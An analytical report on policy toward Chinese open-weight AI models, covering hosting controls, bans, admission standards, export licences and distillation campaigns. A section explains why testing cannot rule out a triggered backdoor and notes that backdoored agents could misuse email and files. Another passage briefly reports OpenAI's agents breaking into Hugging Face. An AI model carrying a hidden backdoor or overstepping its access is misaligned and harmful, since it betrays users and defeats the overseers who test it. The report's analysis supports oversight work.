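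The slant also does not necessarily pass from one model to another. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model responded that the evidence showed the Chinese state had detained Uyghurs. CTGT tested one model and one kind of bias, so its result is weak evidence about whether security flaws pass on in the same way.

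### Why a test cannot rule out a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. American officials fear that a Chinese developer could plant one to steal information. Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of this, and neither CAISI nor Booz Allen reported finding a backdoor. The tests that Just Security proposes might find a backdoor, but a clean result wouldn't rule one out.

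The difficulty is the number of possible triggers. Kimi K3 reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000, according to Moonshot AI. A trigger of only five tokens could therefore take

160,000^5 ≈ 10^26

different forms. An examiner who tried a billion of them every second would need more than three billion years. Sampling helps with ordinary faults but hardly at all with this one. If n randomly chosen prompts produce no bad behaviour, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate on such prompts is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers, that means fewer than one failure in a thousand. Someone who plants a backdoor needs only one prompt to work and will choose one that no examiner is likely to try.

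Having the weights gives an examiner more to study, but the examiner may still miss a backdoor. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, their proof holds even if the examiner can read the weights. They did not study chatbots, and there is no sign that any Chinese developer has used such a method.

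Hartford suggests that sceptics run DeepSeek's weights at home and watch the network traffic to see that the model sends nothing. He is right that a file of weights cannot contact Beijing by itself. But companies increasingly use models as agents with access to email, files and the internet, and an agent with a backdoor could misuse any of these when triggered. A company can reduce the danger by limiting what its agents can reach. This is just as useful with American models, whose developers can't prove that their models have no backdoor either.

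### Where the model runs

Some of the risks come with the weights, and others depend on who operates the computer.

| Risk | Developer's own service in China | American cloud service | Company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Yes | Only if the host passes it on | No |
| The developer changes the model after the test | Yes | No | No |
| Insecure code, political slant or a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
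| A user removes the refusals | Difficult | Difficult if the host controls the weights | Easy |

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. It warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. A government that admits a hosted service would have to test that service directly and repeat the test without warning, because the developer can change the model at any time. If the government has the weights, it can record a checksum (a short code computed from the file) and use it later to confirm that a host is running the same version.

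### Points of control

Regulators can best enforce a rule on the largest models through cloud companies. K3 is too large and costly for most businesses to run themselves, so they will rent access to it. A company that offers K3 as a ready-made service has to advertise it, so an inspector can easily check whether the company has stopped offering it. These companies currently do little screening of their own. Just Security found that Microsoft's documentation says open-weight Chinese models in its catalogue "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". NVIDIA's page offering K3 lists the model's training and testing data as "Undisclosed".

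A customer can also rent bare servers and load K3 without telling the cloud company. To stop this, the cloud company would have to inspect customers' files or make customers declare which models they run. The November 2026 rule on chip exports already requires data centres to identify their customers and find out whether Chinese state companies own those customers, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Identifying a customer is much easier than finding out what software the customer is running.

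Most developers get open weights from repositories, especially Hugging Face, an American company that a US order could reach. Hugging Face could delete K3 and recognise exact copies by their checksum, but changing a single number in the file changes the checksum. Altered versions are common, and the National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The site could ask uploaders which model they started from, but someone trying to evade a ban would lie.

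Apple and Google control which chatbots people can install on their phones, and they removed DeepSeek's app from their stores in Italy in 2025. But an app with an American name can send its users' questions to a Chinese model on a server, and Apple and Google have no simple way to detect this.

Rules for regulated businesses can cover models that a company runs on its own premises, which rules for hosts do not. Banks, hospitals and power companies already open their records to inspectors, who could ask for a list of the models in use. These businesses could also lose their licences if they broke the rules. According to Semafor, financial firms were already hesitant about models based on Chinese releases. Booz Allen recommends blocking Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure.

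Government contractors would face similar checks, but these could miss a Chinese model that a supplier sells under its own name. The Decoder reports that Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, so a contractor that bans Kimi and Qwen by name could still be using a Chinese model through Cursor. The effort to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks has cost billions of dollars. Replacing an AI model should be cheaper than replacing a radio mast, but the company first has to know that the model is Chinese.

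### Once the weights are public

A government has the most control before the developer publishes the weights, and that period can be very short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report on the model is dated 8 July. The British and American institutes were quicker with K3, publishing their findings on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before its weights came out. The review in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would take 30 days, while K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch.

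Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced its own delay in August. The company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The delay gave outside examiners time to study the model, but Z.ai chose its length and would decide what to do with the results.

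Speed also depends on whether officials are willing to publish the results. Writing in Just Security, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department says CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations.

Once a model has been published, a ban does not remove private copies, and users can still download the file from a repository in China or another country that does not apply the ban. Companies also retrain copies for particular jobs, compress them to run on cheaper hardware or remove their refusals. Each change produces a model that the government has not tested. CTGT's experiment shows that a modified copy can be better than the original in one respect, while a copy with its refusals removed is clearly worse in another.

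JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a version later hosted in Europe. A government could retest every altered copy, which would overwhelm a small agency. It could fail every version derived from a failed model, but that would punish a company that had fixed the fault. A workable compromise would be to presume that derived versions fail and let a commercial host apply for a new test, so that the agency only has to examine versions someone wants to sell.

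### Ban the weights or limit the hosting

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless models that fail them are banned, including open-weight models. He quotes an opposing view from Tony Peng, who reports on AI and says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that users generally need a repository or a cloud company to obtain or run a large model, and a ban can apply to both. He thinks a ban would make the model as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web.

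Opponents also say that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards. A Chinese model with its safeguards removed answered when a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked for help making a dangerous virus. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked. He responds that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. The comparison is weak, because a closed model's developer can watch for abuse and cut off the customer. His case is stronger if the test measures what the model can do without its refusals, since removing them would not change the result.

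Bans would also take tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work. Schnapper-Casteras, who is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, uses the episode to argue that governments should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict code. A licence for security researchers to use banned models would answer the objection about defenders and keep the test in place.

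Just Security takes a position between the two. It rejects an immediate ban on Chinese models, but would restrict American companies from hosting those that fail published tests. This approach assumes most people use the models through hosted services. The National Law Review puts Chinese models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different hosts, at about 61%. Hosted use is clearly large, but OpenRouter doesn't count what people run on their own machines. The assumption is fairly safe for a model as big as K3, but much less so for one that fits on a laptop.

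Earlier bans suggest that large companies comply. After Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, Kaspersky closed its American business and moved its customers to another company's product. Apple and Google took TikTok out of their American stores in January 2025 and kept it out for almost a month, even though President Trump had ordered officials not to enforce the law. But both products depended on a company's servers or updates, so these cases are better evidence about hosted models than about weights.

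The DVD-unlocking program in *Corley* is a closer match for a downloaded model, and it remained easy to find long after the court order. But it was tiny, and K3's size makes casual copying much harder. When British internet providers were ordered to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly went to other piracy sites, the economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 did move some users to legal services. Similarly, removing K3 from one repository would probably achieve little, but a rule that covered the main repositories and cloud companies could reduce ordinary use considerably.

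That would be enough to answer the market version of the race argument, because most of the business purchases at stake would then be subject to the same safety conditions. A limit on hosting would do much less against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, which can run private copies abroad. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach them there and would seek China's cooperation by offering access to the American market as an incentive to agree on tests. The United States would have to offer that access on terms a Chinese model could meet.

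## How an admission standard changes competition

In the market version of the race argument, a foreign developer gains because it can skip a test that domestic developers have to pass. An admission standard removes that advantage by requiring imported models to pass the same test. If the test costs a developer T dollars a year and it sells Q tasks a year in the country, it has to earn an extra T/Q dollars per task. Chinese competitors can undercut American developers by that amount if only the Americans take the test. When everyone takes it, any remaining price difference has other causes, such as lower wages or a smaller model.

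Safety testing would probably add little to a developer's costs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that OpenAI could run a set of proposed safety tests for $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. The guess is rough because it relies on the essay's own estimates of what two nonprofits spend on similar tests. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, $25 million is 2.5%. Adding 2.5% to Artificial Analysis' figure for Kimi K3 would raise its cost per task from $0.94 to $0.96, still below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. GLM-5.2 would go from $0.32 to $0.33. So an exemption from testing doesn't explain why Chinese models are cheap, and they would still be cheaper under a common test.

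A fixed cost is also a smaller share of revenue for a company with more sales. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and a $25 million cost would be about 0.04% of that. Requiring the same test of every company would therefore put a small Chinese company at a slight disadvantage, the opposite of the race argument's prediction. The government could avoid this by paying for the tests itself, as it does when CAISI evaluates a model.

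Waiting to release a model costs a developer more than testing it. If a developer has $65 billion in annual revenue and its next model will raise that by 10%, a 30-day delay costs it about $530 million in sales, more than 20 times the price of the tests. If only American developers had to wait, their rivals would gain a lot. Under an admission standard, the rivals must wait too, at least before selling in the same country. A developer whose model fails the tests must also pay to fix it or add safeguards, which may make the model less useful.

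### The example of imported cars

Sacks has complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers and register cars. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Cars are a good example because the United States has applied the same safety rules to domestic and imported ones since the late 1960s. Nobody may import or sell a new car that fails the federal standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some and can order a recall. A foreign manufacturer must also name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

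Japanese carmakers met these standards and still took about a fifth of the American market by 1980, helped by small cars that used little fuel. The common rules kept carmakers from gaining an advantage by skipping safety equipment, but they didn't protect American companies from a competitor with a more attractive product. To provide that protection, the US government pressed Japan to limit its exports, and from 1981 Japan held them to 1.68 million cars a year. An admission standard for AI would likewise leave Chinese developers free to win customers on price.

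The comparison with cars fails in three ways. Officials can check a car at the port or when it is registered, but a company can download a model without any official noticing. Engineers largely agree on how to crash-test a car, but no government has settled on a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. An unsafe car mainly endangers people on the roads where it is driven, while a criminal in another country can use a model to attack an American hospital. A safety standard for AI therefore protects the country that adopts it less than a car standard does, even if it is just as fair to competitors.

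### How much is at stake in the home market

Chinese models account for a large share of some kinds of use, but none of the usual measures covers the whole American market. The National Law Review's figures for OpenRouter and Hugging Face are among the most quoted, as are those from a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, an American startup investor.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
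|---|---|---|
| Tokens passing through OpenRouter, mid-2026 | About 61% go to Chinese models | Direct purchases from developers, chatbot subscriptions, copies on private machines |
| New derivative models on Hugging Face | About 40% build on Alibaba's Qwen | Closed models, private adaptations, how much anyone uses each derivative |
| Founders in Y Combinator's network | Nearly half rely on open-weight models | Businesses outside the network, and which of the models are Chinese |

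AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* reports that by July Chinese open-weight models held seven of the top ten places on OpenRouter, including the first six, and calls this "a price story, not a capability story". OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care a lot about price, and it also serves customers outside the United States. Its figures leave out a bank's purchases of Claude directly from Anthropic and a student's ChatGPT subscription.

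A share of tokens also overstates the share of spending when those tokens are cheaper than others. If Chinese models sold 61% of the tokens at a third of the American price per token, they would receive about 34% of the money, and at a tenth of the price about 14%. Open-weight developers may receive even less, because another company can host the model and keep the payment unless the licence requires a deal with the developer, as K3's does for large hosts. The Hugging Face figure is an even weaker measure of sales. Nobody can publish a derivative of a closed model such as Claude, so the count compares open models only with each other.

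Chinese AI models are widely used, but 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In August, Anthropic alone was on course for $65 billion a year, so if the ratio still held, the six would have been earning at least $6.5 billion a year between them. ChinaTalk (2026) writes that Chinese developers won worldwide adoption and name recognition "at the cost of revenue".

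This competition may still have reduced American developers' earnings. In April, Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that low-cost Chinese models now undercut the market for American AI services. He added that even major American companies use these models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety test wouldn't change that preference, but a good American open-weight model could satisfy it.

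Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast even while price-sensitive customers moved to Chinese models. This weakens the claim that losing customers to foreign rivals would do more harm than safety rules prevent. Requiring the same safety test for domestic and imported models would add little to the number of customers lost, and would reduce it if the test kept out the cheapest Chinese models.

### Markets the standard doesn't reach

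An American admission standard does not apply to foreign companies' sales outside the United States, so its effect on competition there depends on how Congress writes the rule for American developers. If the law bars them from releasing a model anywhere until the model passes, a Chinese rival can sell an untested model in Jakarta while they wait. If the law covers only sales in the United States, American developers can also sell abroad without waiting. That keeps competition even, but foreign customers get untested models from both countries.

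Chinese models already have a strong position in these markets. Several governments are building "sovereign" models to depend less on foreign suppliers, and many of these models start from someone else's open weights. According to the National Law Review, American models underlie more than a third of the sovereign projects built on open models. But the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, a Chinese model, and Singapore's SEA-LION has switched to Qwen as its base.

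Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how America could lose much of the world market. In its scenario, a financial crash pushes Western companies back to premium customers and government contracts, while China sells cheap models everywhere else. Safety rules play no part in this scenario, but it shows that customers in poorer countries may choose on price, and an American company that arrives late and charges more would have trouble winning them back.

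Customers abroad also care whether an American supplier can cut them off. In June, while Commerce's letter was keeping most foreigners from using Fable 5, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that being able to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies too. A published test with a deadline would be much less damaging than an unpublished order, because customers could plan for it. Other governments can set their own conditions, as the EU has, and each one that does leaves fewer markets where untested models have an advantage.

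American developers could hardly lose China, which they already don't serve. As Lohn notes, its internet controls block their services too.

An admission standard has no effect on which models a foreign state uses. China's army and intelligence services can use any model Chinese developers build, even one that would fail an American test. Losing American customers might leave those developers with less money for the next model, but the effect is probably small for most of them because they earn little from open weights. It is probably larger for a company like Moonshot, which also sells API access.

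### Who would pay

Users of cheap models would face the largest cost increases if those models failed the test. By Artificial Analysis' figures, a startup that moved from K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol would pay about 11% more per task. Moving from GLM-5.2 would more than triple its bill, and moving from DeepSeek V4 Pro would multiply it by 26. These are upper limits, because a startup satisfied with DeepSeek doesn't need the best American model and could look for a cheaper one. If the Chinese model passes, the startup pays little or nothing extra.

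An admission standard would also affect researchers and developers who use Chinese models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worries about losing access to all Chinese models, because researchers can modify and study open weights in ways that closed models don't allow. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, argues that American software developers would suffer most if either government restricted American use of Chinese models. Both describe a general loss of access, whereas a test would block only the models that failed it.

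Large American developers would be among those to benefit, because they would face less competition whenever a cheaper model failed the standard. They could also charge more, since Chinese models hold prices down. Michele Catasta of Replit, a company that builds coding tools on other companies' models, told Fortune that this price pressure was "something we would all welcome".

### The letters of July 2026

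American companies sent two letters opposing restrictions after K3's launch. One was from the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for startups, which wrote to the administration on 22 July. Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed it, according to the Atlantic Council. They argued that cutting off foreign open-weight models would be a "tax on intelligence", because their foreign competitors would keep access to the full world market.

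The letter cited the survey of founders. The Atlantic Council writes that nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nearly half ran most of their production work on such models, mainly with American hosts or on their own hardware, but notes that nobody had independently checked the figure. Both versions cover all open-weight models, so neither shows how many startups depend on Chinese ones. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, told Politico that a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately", though he offered no count.

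According to Exame, the startups would accept stricter federal requirements for models controlled by companies in adversary countries when those models are used in government systems or critical infrastructure. They say that hosting or adapting public weights in the United States should not trigger the requirements by itself. They also want American developers to be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. An admission standard for all commercial use would go further, although it could use the same evidence of risk.

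The second letter appeared on 24 July. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed this letter but not the startups' letter. It does not mention China. It concedes that nobody can recall weights once they are public, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix faults. It opposes "premature restrictions" and favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but does not discuss whether a model should have to pass such tests before release.

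Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that the signatories have commercial reasons to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit gets cheaper models. OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain, since it competes with K3. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, fears a government that decides which models companies may offer. The signatories may also have been opposing something unlikely, because Politico's sources said that senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

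Anthropic did not sign the second letter. In a post for the company, Amodei wrote that a ban on open weights would shield American AI companies from competition without addressing the danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called for limits on chip sales to China, as well as the tests for all "sufficiently capable" models and the measures against distillation. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

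The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but links it to the company's ample capital. A fixed cost that Anthropic would barely notice could be significant for a small competitor, so the threshold for "sufficiently capable" matters a lot. Amodei's argument against a ban also applies to his own test, which wouldn't stop a criminal from running a model that failed it.

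### China's proposed export licences

The supply of Chinese models also depends on Beijing's export controls. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) invited comments on the proposal until 15 November.

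A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights and training methods, if the model meets any of three conditions that ChinaTalk sets out:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as overall performance or volume of use.

No Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by late October, but K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size threshold. The rule would not cover K3's published weights, because the proposal exempts technology that is already public. That exemption gives developers a reason to publish their next large models before the rule becomes final.

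Beijing would not necessarily stop open releases after that. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reprints the ministry's explanation that open-sourcing would qualify for automatic licences. Selling access through an API or app would need no licence. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would need one, but the treatment would be easier if the Chinese company ran the model on its own cloud abroad. If Beijing later tightened licensing, Chinese developers would have to rely more on hosted services, which an American standard can control much more easily than downloads. Their foreign customers would also lose one of the main attractions of open weights, which is that no government can switch them off.

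The proposal also affects how an American examiner could test a Chinese model. The restricted technology includes source code and unpublished versions of a model, so a developer might need Beijing's permission to hand them to CAISI. Tests through an API would avoid the problem.

The licensing rules were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. As an interim measure, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the range of activities they must register is unsettled. Registration has not visibly delayed releases so far. Chinese state media, cited by ITHome, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open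 releases and licences to foreign users.

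## How distillation transfers a model's abilities

Chinese models would stay cheap even if every model had to pass the same safety test, and American developers say copying is part of the reason. In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets it skip some of the research and computing that went into the stronger model. How much ability this transfers also affects whether an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too.

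Developers everywhere use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for doing it with permission. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used it in developing its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation, in which a company copies a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

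### From probabilities to plain text

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and uses those to pick a token. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The small probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

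Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, used this information in the 2015 paper that gave distillation its name. They converted the teacher's scores z into probabilities p with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where i is one possible answer and T, the "temperature", is a number that the trainer chooses. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T flattens them, so that differences among the unlikely answers show up more clearly. The student computes its own probabilities q in the same way, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

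L = T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + λ × (−log q_c).

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer, c, a low probability at T = 1, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying by T² keeps the two parts in balance when the trainer changes the temperature.

In one experiment, a small network trained in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits misread 146 of 10,000 test images. When it was also trained to match a larger network's probabilities, it misread 74, close to the larger network's 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The larger network's probabilities had indicated which 2s and 8s looked a little like a 3.

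A company that uses Claude or ChatGPT through an API receives "Canberra" and not the probabilities behind it. As Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, this rules out the original method. The company instead collects the teacher's responses and trains its own model to predict them, token by token:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

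Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's response. Developers use the same loss when they train on text from the internet, so only the source of the text differs.

The two methods are closely related. If the API picks each token according to the teacher's probabilities, then −log q, averaged over very many responses, approaches −Σ p log q, the matching term of the original loss at T = 1. A distiller can therefore learn from a huge number of responses what the probabilities would have shown directly, which is one reason to collect millions of them.

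### Why reasoning and actions are worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the answer to a competition mathematics problem, which may be a single number, learns very little about solving the next problem. Modern models also produce a reasoning trace before they answer, often thousands of tokens long, with intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. A student that imitates the trace learns a procedure it can use on other problems. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these traces "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers.

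For that reason, the leading American developers hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. According to Lambert, Google used to show Gemini's reasoning traces but quickly stopped, probably out of fear of distillation. OpenAI already hid its traces when DeepSeek released R1, and accused DeepSeek of extracting them anyway.

Hiding the reasoning protects much less when the model is working as an agent. ChinaTalk points out that most of the tools a coding agent needs, such as those for editing files and running tests, run on the customer's own computer. Anthropic has to send the commands in a form these tools can read, so a record of the session shows which file the agent opened, what it changed, which test failed and what it tried next. The distiller can also run the finished code and discard sessions that ended in failure, so no expert has to check the examples.

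Copying a successful session takes far less computing than discovering one. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It needs a million tokens, on average, to reach one success. A stronger model might supply a successful attempt to copy in 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning also scores each attempt only at the end, while imitation gives the student model something to learn at every token. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so shortening this stage could save a developer a lot of computing.

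Developers also use stronger models to remove errors and duplicates from training data and to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works after being rewritten in a new programming language.

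### DeepSeek's experiment with R1

The best-known measurement of distillation comes from DeepSeek's own January 2025 paper on R1. The company used the model to help collect about 800,000 training examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only the responses it judged correct. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to imitate the examples, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

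DeepSeek also trained one of the same starting models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. It tested both versions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 30-problem competition for school students.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
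| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Imitation of the 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek's full training | 79.8% |

Imitation brought a much smaller model to within about seven points of its teacher's score, well above what the same model achieved by trial and error. The Hindustan Times cites a later study in which 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

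These were ideal conditions for distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher, could read all of its reasoning and could ask it unlimited questions. Mathematics also has answers that a computer can check. A company distilling Claude has to work around hidden reasoning and account closures. A model like Kimi K3 also starts much closer to its teacher in ability than the small Qwen and Llama models did, so it has less to gain from each example. The experiment is therefore better evidence that distillation works than of how much a leading Chinese developer gains from it.

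### What the copier still has to supply

In the R1 experiment, the results also depended heavily on the student model. All the Qwen models learned from the same 800,000 examples, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, the 7-billion model 55.5% and the 14-billion model 69.7%. A model needs broad knowledge and skill to make good use of a teacher's reasoning, which it gets mostly from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. DeepSeek had to pre-train V3 before it could build R1 on top of it. Distilled text can form part of the pre-training data, but a company that uses it still has to pay for the computing.

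Reinforcement learning at scale is even harder to copy through distillation. According to Lambert, a model at this stage has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts would not show where it goes wrong. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and the student model's developer cannot get them from another model's API. Distilled examples give the model a better starting point, so that it succeeds often enough to learn, but they are not essential. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, starting from the pre-trained model, and raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. A Chinese developer that lost all access to American models could take this slower route, or pay human experts to write out solutions, as American companies already do.

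Adding another model's outputs to a training programme is a research problem. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse. Companies that distil well have therefore developed a skill of their own. Chinese developers have had good reason to practise it because they are short of chips, and buying a competitor's outputs is a way of using that competitor's computers.

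A model trained only to imitate another cannot gain abilities that the other model lacks. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a Chinese technology blog cited by the Hindustan Times, he said that distillation could at best help the company keep closing the gap to the frontier, and would make it hard to move beyond it. He also admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance has income from other businesses, but Moonshot and Zhipu would find such a choice much harder.

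Yet a student model sometimes overtakes its teacher. Lambert recalls that one version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A developer can combine several teachers and then add its own reinforcement learning. The limit on imitation makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a company that mainly copies will take the lead.

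Distillers have no reason to copy a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that when another company distils Claude, general reasoning ability carries over but the protections against misuse do not. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the student model in the 2015 experiment learned to recognise a digit absent from its training examples, so some transfer beyond the subject of the examples would not be surprising.

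### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace the ones Anthropic closes.

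MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on coding and tool use. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered similar subjects, along with images and computer use. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade responses for use in reinforcement learning, and produce politically safe answers to questions about topics such as dissidents. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model more than the old one, which suggests that it would lose something if new models arrived more slowly.

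eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported on a letter Anthropic wrote in June. The letter accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September described much larger campaigns, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the totals for four developers.

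| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

These add up to about 190 million. The Hindustan Times describes the total as more than 180 million messages collected by five firms, while Anthropic's report refers to seven Chinese developers. The other three are Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The period covered by the June accusation against Alibaba overlaps with the later period, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

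Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says the company had Claude write out its reasoning and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs. That second use isn't distillation, because Alibaba wanted the work itself rather than examples to imitate. It would still speed up a follower's progress, and hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't prevent it.

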